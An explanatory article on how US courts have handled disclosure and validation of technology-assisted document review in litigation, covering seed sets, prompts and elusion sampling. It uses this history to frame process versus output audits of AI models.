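# Should AI oversight certify the training process or audit the outputs?

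## What are the two kinds of oversight, and where did courts meet them?

An outsider can check whether a machine-learning system does its job properly through a process audit or an output audit. A process audit examines how the developer built the system, covering the data, training objectives, records and internal controls. An output audit tests what the finished system does. An auditor may do both, but time and access are limited, and developers often resist opening their records.

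US courts faced a version of this choice in lawsuits where one side used machine learning to search its own files for evidence the other side had requested. The first published opinion to approve the practice was *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012, according to the *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023), a survey of court decisions by The Sedona Conference, a nonprofit law and policy institute. Once judges had accepted the software, they had to decide how the other side could check it.

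### The party that searches

Before a US civil case goes to trial, each side can require the other to hand over evidence. Lawyers call this stage discovery, and much of it now concerns emails, chat messages and other electronic files. The requesting party lists what it wants, for example all messages sent between two dates about a pricing decision. The producing party must then search its files for responsive documents, meaning those that fall within the request. It may hold back privileged material, such as confidential exchanges with its lawyers. The set it hands over is called the production.

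Under this arrangement, the party that conducts the search has the most to lose if it is thorough. A single damaging email can decide a case, and the requesting party can hardly complain about a document it has never seen. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) describes gamesmanship as a permanent part of discovery, with lawyers finding ways to avoid producing valuable documents or overwhelming an opponent with irrelevant ones.

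Cost also gives even an honest producing party a reason to stop searching early, because it ordinarily pays for its own search. In 2012 the RAND Corporation attributed 73% of the cost of discovery to review, the work of reading documents and deciding which to hand over, according to EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019). Review is still the most expensive part, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review* (2026).

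Most of the disputes over search software turn on two provisions of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reprints. Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer must sign each response to a discovery request. By signing, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry", the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable or unduly burdensome. A judge must sanction anyone who breaks this rule without substantial justification.

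The rule sets a higher bar for certain disclosures that parties must make without a request. For these, the signature certifies that the material is "complete and correct". That standard does not apply to responses to document requests, so a production that misses some responsive documents is not in itself a violation. The judge has to decide whether the search was reasonable.

Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to unprivileged material that is relevant to a party's claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, courts weigh the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

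The two rules support opposing arguments when a party searches with software. Rule 26(g) makes the quality of the search a legal question, which gives the requesting party a reason to examine the search. But the software's training examples include documents that lawyers have judged not responsive, and the producing party can argue that Rule 26(b)(1) gives its opponent no right to them.

### How the software finds documents

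Technology-assisted review (TAR), which many lawyers call predictive coding, is software that learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and then ranks or classifies the rest. The producing party's team first selects the employees, dates and file types to cover, sometimes narrows the collection with search terms, and sets aside items that the software handles badly, such as images and video. The software then breaks each remaining document into features, typically words, phrases or fragments of words.

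Next, lawyers label a seed set, the first documents that train the software, as responsive or not responsive. They may choose these documents by judgement or at random, or write an artificial one in the language of the request. The software uses the labels to find which features tend to occur in responsive documents. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) consider logistic regression one of the two most effective algorithms for this. It estimates how well each feature separates responsive documents from the others, then combines those estimates into a probability that each document is responsive. The software can then rank the whole collection by that probability.

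EDRM/Duke Law warn that if a request covers ten topics and the lawyers' examples cover only five, the software may miss documents on the other five. An opponent who inspected the examples might notice the gap.

In the older form of TAR, training is a separate stage that comes to an end. After the seed set, the software selects more documents, often the ones whose classification is least certain, and lawyers label them in rounds. The training set is all the documents used for training. Many teams track progress with a control set, a random sample that lawyers label at the start and set aside. When more training no longer improves the software's results on that sample, the team freezes the model and applies it to the remaining documents.

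The team then picks a cut-off in the ranking. Documents above it go to lawyers for a further check or, in some cases, straight into the production. The team leaves out the documents below it, called the null set, as not responsive, and most of them are never read by a person. Moving the cut-off down catches more responsive documents but also brings in more irrelevant ones, so the choice depends partly on the budget.

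In validation, the last step, lawyers read a random sample, often from the null set, and estimate how much the process missed. The estimate has a margin of error.

Continuous active learning has no separate training stage. Lawyers start with one or more responsive examples, the software ranks the collection, and the lawyers read some of the top-ranked documents. The software retrains on their decisions and ranks the remaining documents again, and the cycle repeats. It ends when very few of the top-ranked documents are responsive and those few are neither new nor important. Guha and colleagues repeat a comparison with making popcorn, where the cook has to decide when the popping has slowed enough to stop.

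An example from EDRM/Duke Law shows how much the two forms differ in scale. Suppose a collection holds 200,000 documents, 20,000 of them responsive, and the team wants to find 80% of the responsive ones. With one-time training, lawyers might label 400 to 2,000 documents for the control set and a similar number for training. With continuous active learning, they would read at least 16,000 documents, all of which would train the software.

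One-time training leaves a bounded set of examples that the producing party could hand over to an opponent who wants to inspect the training. Under continuous active learning, there may be no separate training set to share, as a New York court observed in 2015 in a decision that The Sedona Conference summarises. The court also noted research suggesting that the seed set may have little or no effect on the result under this method.

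Grossman and Cormack, who own the trademark on the continuous form's name, regard it as the most effective form when lawyers will read every document before producing it. EDRM/Duke Law decline to say which form works better, because the answer may depend on the size of the collection and the share of responsive documents in it.

### Recall, precision and elusion

Three measures recur in arguments about whether a search was good enough. The example below is one from EDRM/Duke Law, scaled down by a factor of a thousand. In a collection of 1,000 documents, 100 are responsive. The software marks 200 as responsive and leaves out the other 800.

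| | Actually responsive | Actually not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Left out (null set) | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the process found, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of documents marked responsive that are responsive, here 80 out of 200, or 40%. Elusion is the share of the null set that is responsive, here 20 out of 800, or 2.5%. Recall and elusion reflect the same 20 missed documents, but a reader who saw only the elusion figure might not guess that the process had missed a fifth of the responsive documents.

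No measure is enough alone. Software that marked all 1,000 documents as responsive would reach 100% recall but only 10% precision. Guha and colleagues report that parties commonly agree on a recall of 70 to 80%, while an acceptable precision depends on the case.

A recall figure also needs a label for the part of the work it covers. Grossman and Cormack distinguish the software's recall from "end-to-end recall", which also accounts for mistakes by the people who review the software's selections. If lawyers check the 200 marked documents in the example and recognise only 68 of the 80 responsive ones, the software's recall is still 80%, but end-to-end recall is 68%.

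In a real case, nobody would know that exactly 100 documents are responsive without reading all 1,000. Lawyers estimate the number from samples and have to trust whoever labels them, but EDRM/Duke Law mention studies in which human reviewers disagreed as much as half the time about which documents were relevant.

Searchers are also poor judges of their own success. In a 1985 study that Grossman and Cormack recount, David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and paralegals use keywords to search for documents about a train accident in the San Francisco Bay Area. For each of 51 topics, they searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but their average recall was 20%. Precision was 79%, so most of what they saw was relevant, which may have helped persuade them that the search was going well. The study tested keyword search, years before TAR, but it gives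 a reason for outside checks even when searchers are honest.

TAR can do much better than that, but not every TAR method does. In 2011 Grossman and Cormack published an experiment in which two TAR methods were at least as effective as having people read every document, for a tiny fraction of the effort. They drew on a series of tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most of the TAR methods in those tests had inferior results. A court that accepted TAR in general had therefore settled very little about the particular search before it.

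A certifying body could in principle have approved tools and test procedures in advance. Grossman and Cormack wrote that no organisation had taken on that role as of January 2021. Litigants had to vet the tools themselves, and judges dealt with the disagreements case by case.

### From document review to AI models

The question of external audits now arises mostly for large language models, which produce text and, increasingly, carry out tasks on computers. Developers build them in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make it better at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In later training, the model produces answers or attempts tasks, people or automated graders score the results, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Before release, developers test the model for what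 it can do and for behaviour they want to prevent. An outside auditor might be a government institute, a specialist firm or a group of academic researchers. Auditors can examine only what the developer chooses, or is legally required, to show them.

The developer is in roughly the same position as the producing party. It holds the records, knows the system best, and may lose money or time if someone finds a serious fault. The seed set corresponds to the training data, the lawyers' labels to the scores that graders give in later training, and the production to the model's behaviour. In this analogy, a requesting party that asks to see the seed set is asking for a small process audit, and one that asks for a sample of the null set is asking for an output audit.

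The comparison still has to be tested. Lawyers can read a seed set of several hundred documents in full, but no auditor could read all of a model's pretraining data. The comparison may be weaker for outputs than for training. A production comes from a fixed collection, and someone could in principle check whether each document in that collection was responsive. A model's behaviour can't be checked exhaustively in this way, because people can give it new instructions for as long as it is in use.

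## Did courts make parties reveal how the software was trained?

Courts mostly did not. In the earliest TAR cases, judges praised producing parties that shared their training documents with the other side, and several parties did so by agreement. When a producing party refused, most judges either doubted that they could order disclosure or wanted evidence of a fault in the production before ordering it. The law remains unsettled. In July 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Uber to hand over a sample of its training documents, and litigants have begun to argue about prompts, the written instructions that steer newer AI tools.

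### Openness by agreement

In *Da Silva Moore*, five women sued the advertising group Publicis and its US public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. MSL wanted to use TAR on about three million emails. The plaintiffs accepted the technology but distrusted MSL's plan for it. At a conference in December 2011, the magistrate judge, Andrew Peck, told MSL it would have to give the plaintiffs its seed set, including the non-responsive documents, so that they could object if MSL was "not appropriately training the computer". As Peck recounts in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012), MSL agreed, so he never had to order it.

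MSL's senior lawyers built the seed set from a random sample of 2,399 emails, others they chose by judgement, and the top fifty results of a series of keyword searches. They also labelled 4,000 documents found with the plaintiffs' keywords. MSL promised to show the plaintiffs all of these documents and their labels, except the privileged ones. It would then train the software in seven rounds of at least 500 documents and check a random sample of 2,399 documents the software had rejected. The plaintiffs would see those documents too.

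Peck wrote that this openness had made it easier to approve TAR because it reduced fears about the "black box" of the technology. He urged lawyers in later cases to at least discuss such openness, though he noted that not all experienced lawyers thought it necessary. The plaintiffs could see every training example, but they still complained that nobody had fixed how many relevant documents the final sample could contain before MSL's search counted as a failure. Peck thought it was too early to set a limit, because one very important missed document might matter more than several that added nothing.

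Other courts in those years also relied on cooperation. In *Actos* (2012), experts from each side labelled the seed set together. In *Bridgestone v. IBM* (2014), the judge let Bridgestone switch to TAR midway through the case and said he expected "full openness". Bridgestone offered to disclose its seed documents, responsive or not. Accounts of the *Federal Housing Finance Agency* litigation (2012) conflict. Peck wrote in his 2015 opinion in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that the judge had required full access to the seed set, but the Sedona Conference counts the litigation among the cases in which the producing party volunteered access. If the Sedona Conference is right, none of these courts forced a producing party to disclose its seed set.

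The strongest language in favor of disclosure came from a Nevada case, *Progressive v. Delaney* (2014), in which the judge wrote that technology-assisted review (TAR) requires "an unprecedented degree of transparency and cooperation among counsel". But Progressive, an insurer, had agreed to a different method of review and then switched to TAR without its opponent's consent, which makes the remark weaker support for a general duty to disclose.

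### When the producing party refused

When a party refused to reveal how it had trained its software, a judge needed legal authority to order disclosure, and two judges found none. In *Biomet* (2013), a set of lawsuits over hip implants, the plaintiffs asked for the whole seed set used to train the software. Judge Miller said they wanted irrelevant or privileged documents "used to tell the algorithm what not to find". He concluded that Rule 26(b)(1) did not entitle them to these documents, and he was "puzzled as to the authority" for going beyond the rule. He added that the Sedona Conference's call for lawyers to cooperate in discovery did not expand a court's powers.

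A Nebraska court reached the same result in *Aurora* (2015) with some reluctance. It found the producing party's objection "supported by the language, if not the spirit" of the rules. Both courts encouraged the producing party to reconsider. The Nebraska court added that cooperating now would reduce the party's risk of having to repeat the search if the software's training later proved faulty.

The relevance argument is strong if taken literally. An email about office parking does not become relevant to a dispute over hip implants because a lawyer used it to train the software as an example of an irrelevant document. But the requesting party wants to check whether the lawyers marked relevant documents as irrelevant. A judge who refuses to order disclosure of the documents marked irrelevant, on the ground that they are irrelevant, assumes that the lawyers labelled them correctly, which is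 the point in dispute.

In *Dynamo Holdings* (2014), the US Tax Court declined to tell a party how to review its documents, just as it would not decide whether a paralegal or a senior attorney should read a box of paper files. If the tax authority later believed the response was incomplete, and could support that belief, it could return to court.

Peck quoted that passage with approval in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, a dispute between two mining companies. Three years earlier he had told MSL that it would have to disclose its seed set. Now he wrote that requesting parties could instead check the work by estimating recall at the end of the review, looking for gaps in the production, or examining samples of the documents that the process had classed as non-responsive. He still preferred cooperation, and he described the earlier decisions as split. He didn't have to choose between them, because the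 companies had agreed to show each other the unprivileged documents in their control sets and to use samples with a margin of error of two percentage points.

### What a seed set can reveal

Peck's view that seed sets matter less under continuous active learning drew on an experiment by Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman, reported in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014). They compared three ways of training the software on eight review tasks, four from a 2009 series of public tests and four from real legal matters. A program stood in for the lawyer and supplied labels whenever the software needed them. For each method, Cormack and Grossman measured how recall rose with the number of documents a person would have had to read.

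In passive learning, the software did not choose the documents it was trained on. In simple active learning, it selected the documents whose classification was least certain, until training stopped. When the seed set came from a simple keyword search, simple and continuous active learning both required significantly less reading than passive learning to reach any given level of recall. The continuous method generally did best, and lawyers using it did not have to decide when the software had been trained enough.

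The choice of seed set still mattered among the passive methods, where training on documents from a keyword search led to significantly less reading than training on randomly chosen ones. So when training happens only once, a requesting party has good reason to ask how its opponent chose the examples. The experiment measured effort, though, and doesn't show whether a requesting party who read the seed set would notice bad training.

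Grossman and Cormack made their broader case against disclosure in an exchange over Rule 26(g), the certification rule. Karl Schieneman and Thomas Gricks argued in 2013 that the rule implies certain duties in training and testing the software. Grossman and Cormack replied in 2014 that courts could make TAR less effective and more expensive by imposing some of these duties. The two sides disagreed less about disclosure. Schieneman and Gricks wrote that Rule 26(g) does not oblige lawyers to reveal how they collect and review documents. Grossman and Cormack wrote that disclosing the seed or training set "offers false comfort to the requesting party".

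Their trademark gave them a commercial interest in the form of TAR that depends least on the seed set, but much of the argument holds. Lawyers can label every training document correctly and still miss relevant files, because they set the cut-off too high or use search terms that remove most of those files before the software processes them. Some wrong labels may also do little harm. In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), the judge accepted software trained on more than 7,000 documents even though reviewers had at first mislabelled five of the 20 she examined.

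The seed set can still be useful to an opponent. Suppose a request covers every discussion of a price rise, but the producing party's lawyers count only the formal price lists as responsive. If the software finds 90% of those lists and the same lawyers label the final validation sample, they will report 90% recall even though nearly all the discussions are missing. An opponent who saw the training documents labeled non-responsive could spot the mistake within a few pages.

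### Deference unless something is missing

Judges who wanted to leave search methods to the producing party could cite Principle 6 of The Sedona Principles, a set of recommendations on electronic documents. Under this principle, responding parties are "best situated" to choose the procedures and technology for producing their own files. The principle comes from The Sedona Conference, whose call for cooperation Peck had endorsed in *Da Silva Moore*, so lawyers on either side of a disclosure dispute could quote the organisation.

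Peck himself applied the principle in *Hyles v. New York City* (2016). The plaintiff wanted him to make the city use TAR, and he agreed with her that it is generally cheaper and better than keyword search. He refused anyway, because the city owed her a reasonable and proportionate search and did not have to use the best tool.

In *Entrata v. Yardi* (2018), a federal court in Utah extended this deference to disclosure. Yardi asked for the complete methodology and results of Entrata's TAR process to judge whether the production was adequate. The magistrate judge refused because Yardi had given no specific example of a deficiency. The district judge upheld the decision, quoting Schieneman and Gricks on Rule 26(g). In *Kaye v. New York City Health and Hospitals Corp.* (2020), the court stated more generally that a receiving party has no right "in the first instance" to examine how the other side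 made its production. The receiving party must first identify some deficiency, and the inquiry must be proportionate to the case.

The facts of both cases unusually favoured the producing party. Yardi had waited until the last day for gathering factual evidence, long after a deadline for raising questions about search methods. In *Kaye*, the defendants had already named their software and described their workflow and validation method. The plaintiff also wanted information about the search terms that had narrowed the collection before TAR, but had not first discussed this with the defendants. A judge could distinguish either case if the request were early and narrow and the producing party were secretive.

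This deference rests partly on the view that TAR should not have to meet a higher standard than older methods. Peck warned in *Rio Tinto* that lawyers would avoid TAR if they expected to spend more on court fights than it saved them. The worry is reasonable, because a party would face fewer questions if it chose keyword search, which can perform far worse, as the 1985 train-accident study found. But software can repeat a mistaken label across hundreds of thousands of documents, whereas one tired reviewer affects only the documents he or she reads. A mistaken instruction to a team of reviewers would spread in much the same way as a software error, so equal treatment might mean asking more questions about manual review too.

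Showing training documents has a modest direct cost because lawyers have already read them, so the producing party mainly has to remove privileged ones. Arguing about individual labels costs more, but a judge can limit that expense by ordering a small sample.

### The order against Uber

Thomas Hixson, a magistrate judge in California, took that approach in *FTC v. Uber* on July 2, 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) quotes the order at length. Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and said it was a quarter of the way through. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition and consumer protection agency, extrapolated to a total of 72,000 and called that "shockingly low". Uber expected the total to be about 156,000, because its estimate of progress had left out Slack messages.

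They also disagreed about why only 10% of the documents under review were responsive. Uber said its broad search terms had caught a lot of irrelevant material. The FTC suspected that Uber's reviewers were reading its requests too narrowly. Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data". He ordered Uber to produce a random sample of 300 unprivileged documents that its reviewers had marked as non-responsive in the initial seed set. If the sample showed faulty training, he could order Uber to retrain the software.

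Uber wanted to draw the sample from the software's output. Hixson preferred the seed set, partly because the 10% rate had held fairly steady, which suggested that the reviewers had been consistent from the start. Uber could also deliver a seed-set sample by July 10, when a check on the training could still change the search. Nobody could draw a sample from the final output until production ended on July 13. Because 11 days were left, Hixson also refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%.

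Uber argued that its training documents were protected as work product, meaning material that reveals how a lawyer is preparing a case. John Facciola and Philip Favro had argued in a 2015 article that seed sets may deserve this protection. Hixson replied that if marking a document as non-responsive revealed a lawyer's thinking, then so did marking one as responsive, and no party would ever have to produce anything. That is a good answer to a claim about labels, but it is weaker when lawyers have picked the examples by hand, because their selection may show which people and events worry them. A random sample reveals less about those concerns. Peck had proposed another limit in 2011, writing that lawyers should have to show how they labelled a document but not explain why.

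The FTC had not identified a missing document, so it might well have lost under a strict reading of *Kaye*. Hixson relied on the FTC's doubts about the responsiveness rate and on Uber's failure to show the agency either training or validation results. A year earlier, a similar order had favored Uber in lawsuits by passengers alleging sexual assault. According to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*, the court let Uber sample the plaintiffs' social media activity and check which items their lawyers had considered responsive.

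### Are prompts the new seed sets?

A document review by generative AI may have no seed set to disclose. Lawyers instead write a prompt that describes the case and what counts as responsive, and a large language model applies it to each document. Relativity aiR, a commercial tool that works this way, returns a recommendation, the passages that support it and a written explanation, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

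The first major ruling on this kind of review came two days before the Uber order, in the same federal district. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn disclosed that it would filter its files with 25 search strings and let Relativity aiR make the final decisions on responsiveness, with people checking samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for estimates of elusion, the error rate and the number of people checking the tool's work, but did not object to the tool making those decisions.

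The magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused. She treated aiR as a form of TAR, and the case's order on electronic documents required the parties to disclose only that they were using TAR. The plaintiffs had identified no specific deficiency in the production. They pointed to the 204,444 documents under review, but Beeler did not think that number was enough.

The decision exposes a weakness in the case for keeping training documents closed. In *Rio Tinto*, Peck had reasoned that requesting parties could rely on recall estimates and samples of the null set. The LinkedIn plaintiffs asked for such figures and did not get them. ComplexDiscovery points out that only the producing party has the data to measure elusion, yet its opponent must find a gap in the production before seeing the figure. An opponent can sometimes find one by comparing the production with other sources or looking for missing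 email threads, but this is hard when the missing documents exist nowhere else.

In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), now in private practice, presents *Schulte* as an extension of *Da Silva Moore*. The cases are alike in the courts' willingness to accept new software, but they differ greatly in openness, since MSL had promised in *Da Silva Moore* to show its opponents every unprivileged document it used for training and testing.

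Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that much of the difference between *Schulte* and the Uber order may be due to what the parties had agreed in advance. Beeler had a disclosure clause to apply, and Berman and colleagues expect courts to vary more where no such agreement exists.

Some parties agree to much more. On July 7, 2026, another magistrate judge in the district entered an agreed protocol in *James v. Cerebras*. It requires logs of successive prompt versions and caps elusion at 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) says the Cerebras parties agreed to exchange nearly everything the LinkedIn plaintiffs had failed to obtain, plus the prompts. Kelly Twigger, who discussed the protocol on her podcast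 *Meet and Confer*, said she would never have agreed to it and was unsure why the parties had.

Lawyers negotiate detailed terms for conventional TAR as well. In the *Joint Progress Report* (2026), filed in an antitrust case against the health-payments company Zelis, both sides agreed that anyone using one-time training would start with at least 1,750 randomly chosen documents. The producing party would also report its final recall, precision and margin of error.

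A court has ordered disclosure of prompts over an objection, but in a different setting. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, the foundation's expert witness, Naomi Oreskes, used AI tools to choose which of Shell's documents to study more closely. On May 18, 2026, a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the foundation to hand over her prompts. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) explains that the judge considered them part of her methodology, which the other side may examine. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) reports that the district court then suspended the order while it considered the foundation's objection.

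Courts examine an expert's methods more closely than a lawyer's search. In *Da Silva Moore*, the plaintiffs wanted Peck to apply the reliability test for expert evidence to MSL's software. He refused because that test governs what experts may tell a jury, not how lawyers find emails. Oreskes was using AI to form opinions for the case, so her prompts were part of an expert's methods. Favro, in *Court Issues Production Order for AI Search Prompts*, calls prompts a new frontier in search disputes but notes that the ruling concerned only expert discovery.

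Litigants' own prompts raise a separate question. In *Warner*, a court protected a self-represented litigant's prompts. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026) explains that the litigant had prepared the material for litigation, and that typing it into an AI tool was not the same as showing it to an opponent.

Courts have not settled whether an opponent can see the prompts that lawyers write to tell the software which documents to produce. Berman and colleagues compare these prompts to the instructions that lawyers give human reviewers, which courts generally treat as work product, and they advise lawyers to label prompts as work product too. The work-product claim is stronger for prompts than it was for seed sets, because a seed set consists mostly of business records that existed before the lawsuit, while a prompt is the lawyer's own description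 of the case.

A prompt may also be more useful to an opponent, because it could state that only formal price lists count as responsive, a rule the opponent would have to infer from a seed set. But even a well-written prompt would not prove that the model had applied it correctly to 200,000 documents, so Grossman and Cormack's warning about false comfort also applies to prompts.

Disclosure also depends on whether someone kept the prompts. Minerva26 reported in *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (December 2, 2026) that a district judge, apparently in the Shell case, had found that the prompts an expert's team used to select documents were part of the basis for the expert's opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts.

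## How is a finished production tested, and how reliable is the test?

Lawyers usually test a finished production by estimating elusion from a random sample of the null set, the documents the search left out. Peck recommended such tests in *Rio Tinto* as an alternative to inspecting the training. They are good at exposing a search that has failed badly, but they are much less precise than the figures lawyers attach to them suggest, and the result depends heavily on who reads the sample.

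### Why lawyers sample 2,401 documents

The protocol that Peck approved in *Rio Tinto* defined a "statistically valid sample" as a random sample large enough to give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. Before producing documents, each company had to read such a sample of the documents its software had classed as non-responsive. It then had to tell its opponent how many documents the software had rejected, how many the company had sampled, how many of those were responsive, and the "implied rate of Recall".

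A confidence level of 95% means that if lawyers drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. For a sample of n documents in which a share p is responsive, the usual approximation is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. Nobody knows p before reading the sample, so the standard calculation assumes 50%, the value that gives the widest margin. For a margin of 0.02, the formula rearranges to:

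n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² = 2,401

The formula for the margin of error does not include the size of the collection. A sample of 2,401 documents gives almost the same margin for a collection of ten million as for one of 100,000, so the test takes relatively little work in large cases.

### From elusion to recall

Suppose a search has left out 950,000 documents. Lawyers read a random sample of 2,401 of them and find 12 that are responsive. Elusion is 12 ÷ 2,401, or about 0.5%, which suggests that the search missed about 4,750 responsive documents.

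The two-point margin is of little use here because it assumed that half the null set was responsive. Taken literally, it puts elusion anywhere between zero and 2.5%, or up to 23,750 missed documents. A binomial calculation, which suits small counts, uses the 12 documents the lawyers found and gives a 95% range of about 0.26% to 0.87%, or roughly 2,450 to 8,300 missed documents.

To calculate recall, lawyers also need the number of responsive documents the search found, which they can't get from a sample of the null set. The table applies the same sample result to two searches, treating the number found as exact.

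| Responsive documents found | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall | 95% range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 4,750 | 89% | 83–94% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 51% | 38–67% |

Both searches have an elusion rate of 0.5%, and the lawyers in both could truthfully say they had used a sample with a two-point margin at 95% confidence. Yet one search found almost nine-tenths of the responsive documents and the other about half. To estimate recall within two points for the search that found 5,000 responsive documents, lawyers would have to sample more than 100,000 documents. Grossman and Cormack call the idea that a simple sample of about 2,400 documents gives recall within two points "simply false".

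They also point out that a useless search can have a low elusion rate. If 1% of a collection is responsive and the software rejects every document, elusion is only 1%.

Some parties have nevertheless used elusion as a pass mark. Rio Tinto's vendor planned to stop when the share of responsive documents in its sample of rejected ones fell "within the margin of error". If that meant 2%, it could have stopped with 19,000 responsive documents left in a null set of 950,000. The 3% cap that the parties in *James v. Cerebras* agreed in 2026 would allow 28,500, and a search that had found 40,000 responsive documents would then have a recall of only 58%. A cap on elusion makes sense only if the parties already know roughly what share of the collection is responsive.

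Even a sample with no responsive documents leaves some doubt. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if lawyers read 1,600 documents from the null set and find none responsive, up to 0.23% of the set could still be responsive at 95% confidence. In a null set of 950,000, that is almost 2,200 documents.

### The *Broiler Chicken* order

A fuller test also samples the documents the search found and separates the software's mistakes from those of human reviewers. Gilbert (2018) ordered such a test in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case about the US market for chickens raised for meat. Maura Grossman was the special master, an expert the court had appointed to handle technical disputes.

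When a producing party believed it had found substantially all the responsive documents, it had to draw three random samples: 500 documents that the review had marked responsive, 500 that human reviewers had marked non-responsive, and 2,000 that the software had excluded without anyone reading them. A party that had used only human reviewers also had to sample 3,000 documents: 500 that they had marked responsive and 2,500 that they had not.

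The party then mixed the 3,000 documents and gave them to a lawyer who knew the case. This lawyer labelled each document without knowing which group it came from or how anyone had labelled it before. Such blind review matters even when the lawyer is honest. Grossman and Cormack cite research suggesting that reviewers' judgements shift when they know where a document came from.

The order's formula multiplies the size of each group by the responsive share of its sample. Suppose a collection of one million documents gives these results:

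| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review marked responsive | 50,000 | 500 | 400 | 40,000 |
| Reviewers marked non-responsive | 50,000 | 500 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Software excluded | 900,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 4,500 |

The collection holds about 47,000 responsive documents, of which the review found 40,000, so recall is 85%. The 95% range is roughly 79% to 90%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the documents the software excluded, because ten responsive documents in the sample represent 4,500 in the collection. This is a good reason to take the largest sample from that group. If the lawyers had ignored the reviewers' mistakes, they would have reported 90% recall.

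The producing party had to give its opponent and the special master the recall estimate, a table of the lawyer's labels, and a copy of every unprivileged responsive document in the sample that it had not already produced or set aside for production. The two sides would then discuss whether the review was substantially complete. If they disagreed, the special master would decide, and either side could ask the court to review her decision. The order required the parties to consider not only the recall estimate but also whether the missed documents were new and important or merely repeated what the production already contained.

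The test had two weaknesses. The opponent did not receive the sampled documents that the lawyer had labelled non-responsive, so it could not check those labels. The lawyer could also have worked on the original review. If the lawyer and the first reviewers misread the request in the same way, such as by counting only formal price lists as responsive, blind review does not correct the error.

The test also covered only the documents left after any keyword filtering. The order assumed the parties had already established that this remaining collection was adequate, so the recall estimate left out any responsive documents that the keywords had removed.

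In *"Transparency," "Discovery-on-Discovery" Type Disclosures, and Party-Opponent Validation in eDiscovery* (2019), Paul Weiner and Denise Backhouse, lawyers at the employment law firm Littler Mendelson, object to the order as a model for other cases. They argue that no federal rule requires a party to let its opponent validate a production. They also complain that under the order "your adversary determines when your review is complete", which is an exaggeration because the special master resolved disagreements. Their stronger points are that the parties had heavily negotiated many of the case's protocols, and that the dispute concerned a market allegedly worth more than $30 billion a year. A judge in a small employment case could reasonably order much less validation.

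Weiner and Backhouse suggest that a requesting party should give something in return, such as a promise not to seek sanctions over conduct that followed the protocol. Such a promise seems fair if it covers complaints about the choice of search method, but it would defeat the purpose of the test if it also prevented the requesting party from acting on a bad result.

At least one other court took a similar approach. In *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia issued a validation order that opens with almost the same quality-control requirement.

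### Testing a keyword search

Lawyers can sample a null set whatever search method produced it. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois applied the test to keyword search. The plaintiffs accused a drug company of breaking antitrust and racketeering laws in pricing one of its drugs. Both sides had agreed to search with keywords, but they disagreed about what should happen after the production.

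Mallinckrodt offered to discuss further search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed certain categories of documents were missing. The plaintiffs wanted it to read a random sample of the documents that matched none of the keywords, large enough to give a two-point margin of error at 95% confidence. The magistrate judge, Iain Johnston, sided with the plaintiffs.

Johnston reasoned that any search will miss some relevant documents and that a random sample can reveal how many. He therefore considered sampling part of the reasonable inquiry that Rule 26(g) requires. Mallinckrodt gave no reason why a test that works for TAR would not work for keywords. It argued that the sample would be expensive but offered no evidence. Johnston noted that the case involved a lot of money and an important drug, and he told Mallinckrodt it could return if it had evidence of the burden.

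Mallinckrodt's proposal resembled the rule that courts later applied in *Entrata* and *Kaye*, but Johnston did not require the plaintiffs to identify a deficiency before anyone had looked for one. Under his reasoning, the LinkedIn plaintiffs might have obtained the elusion estimate that Beeler refused to order.

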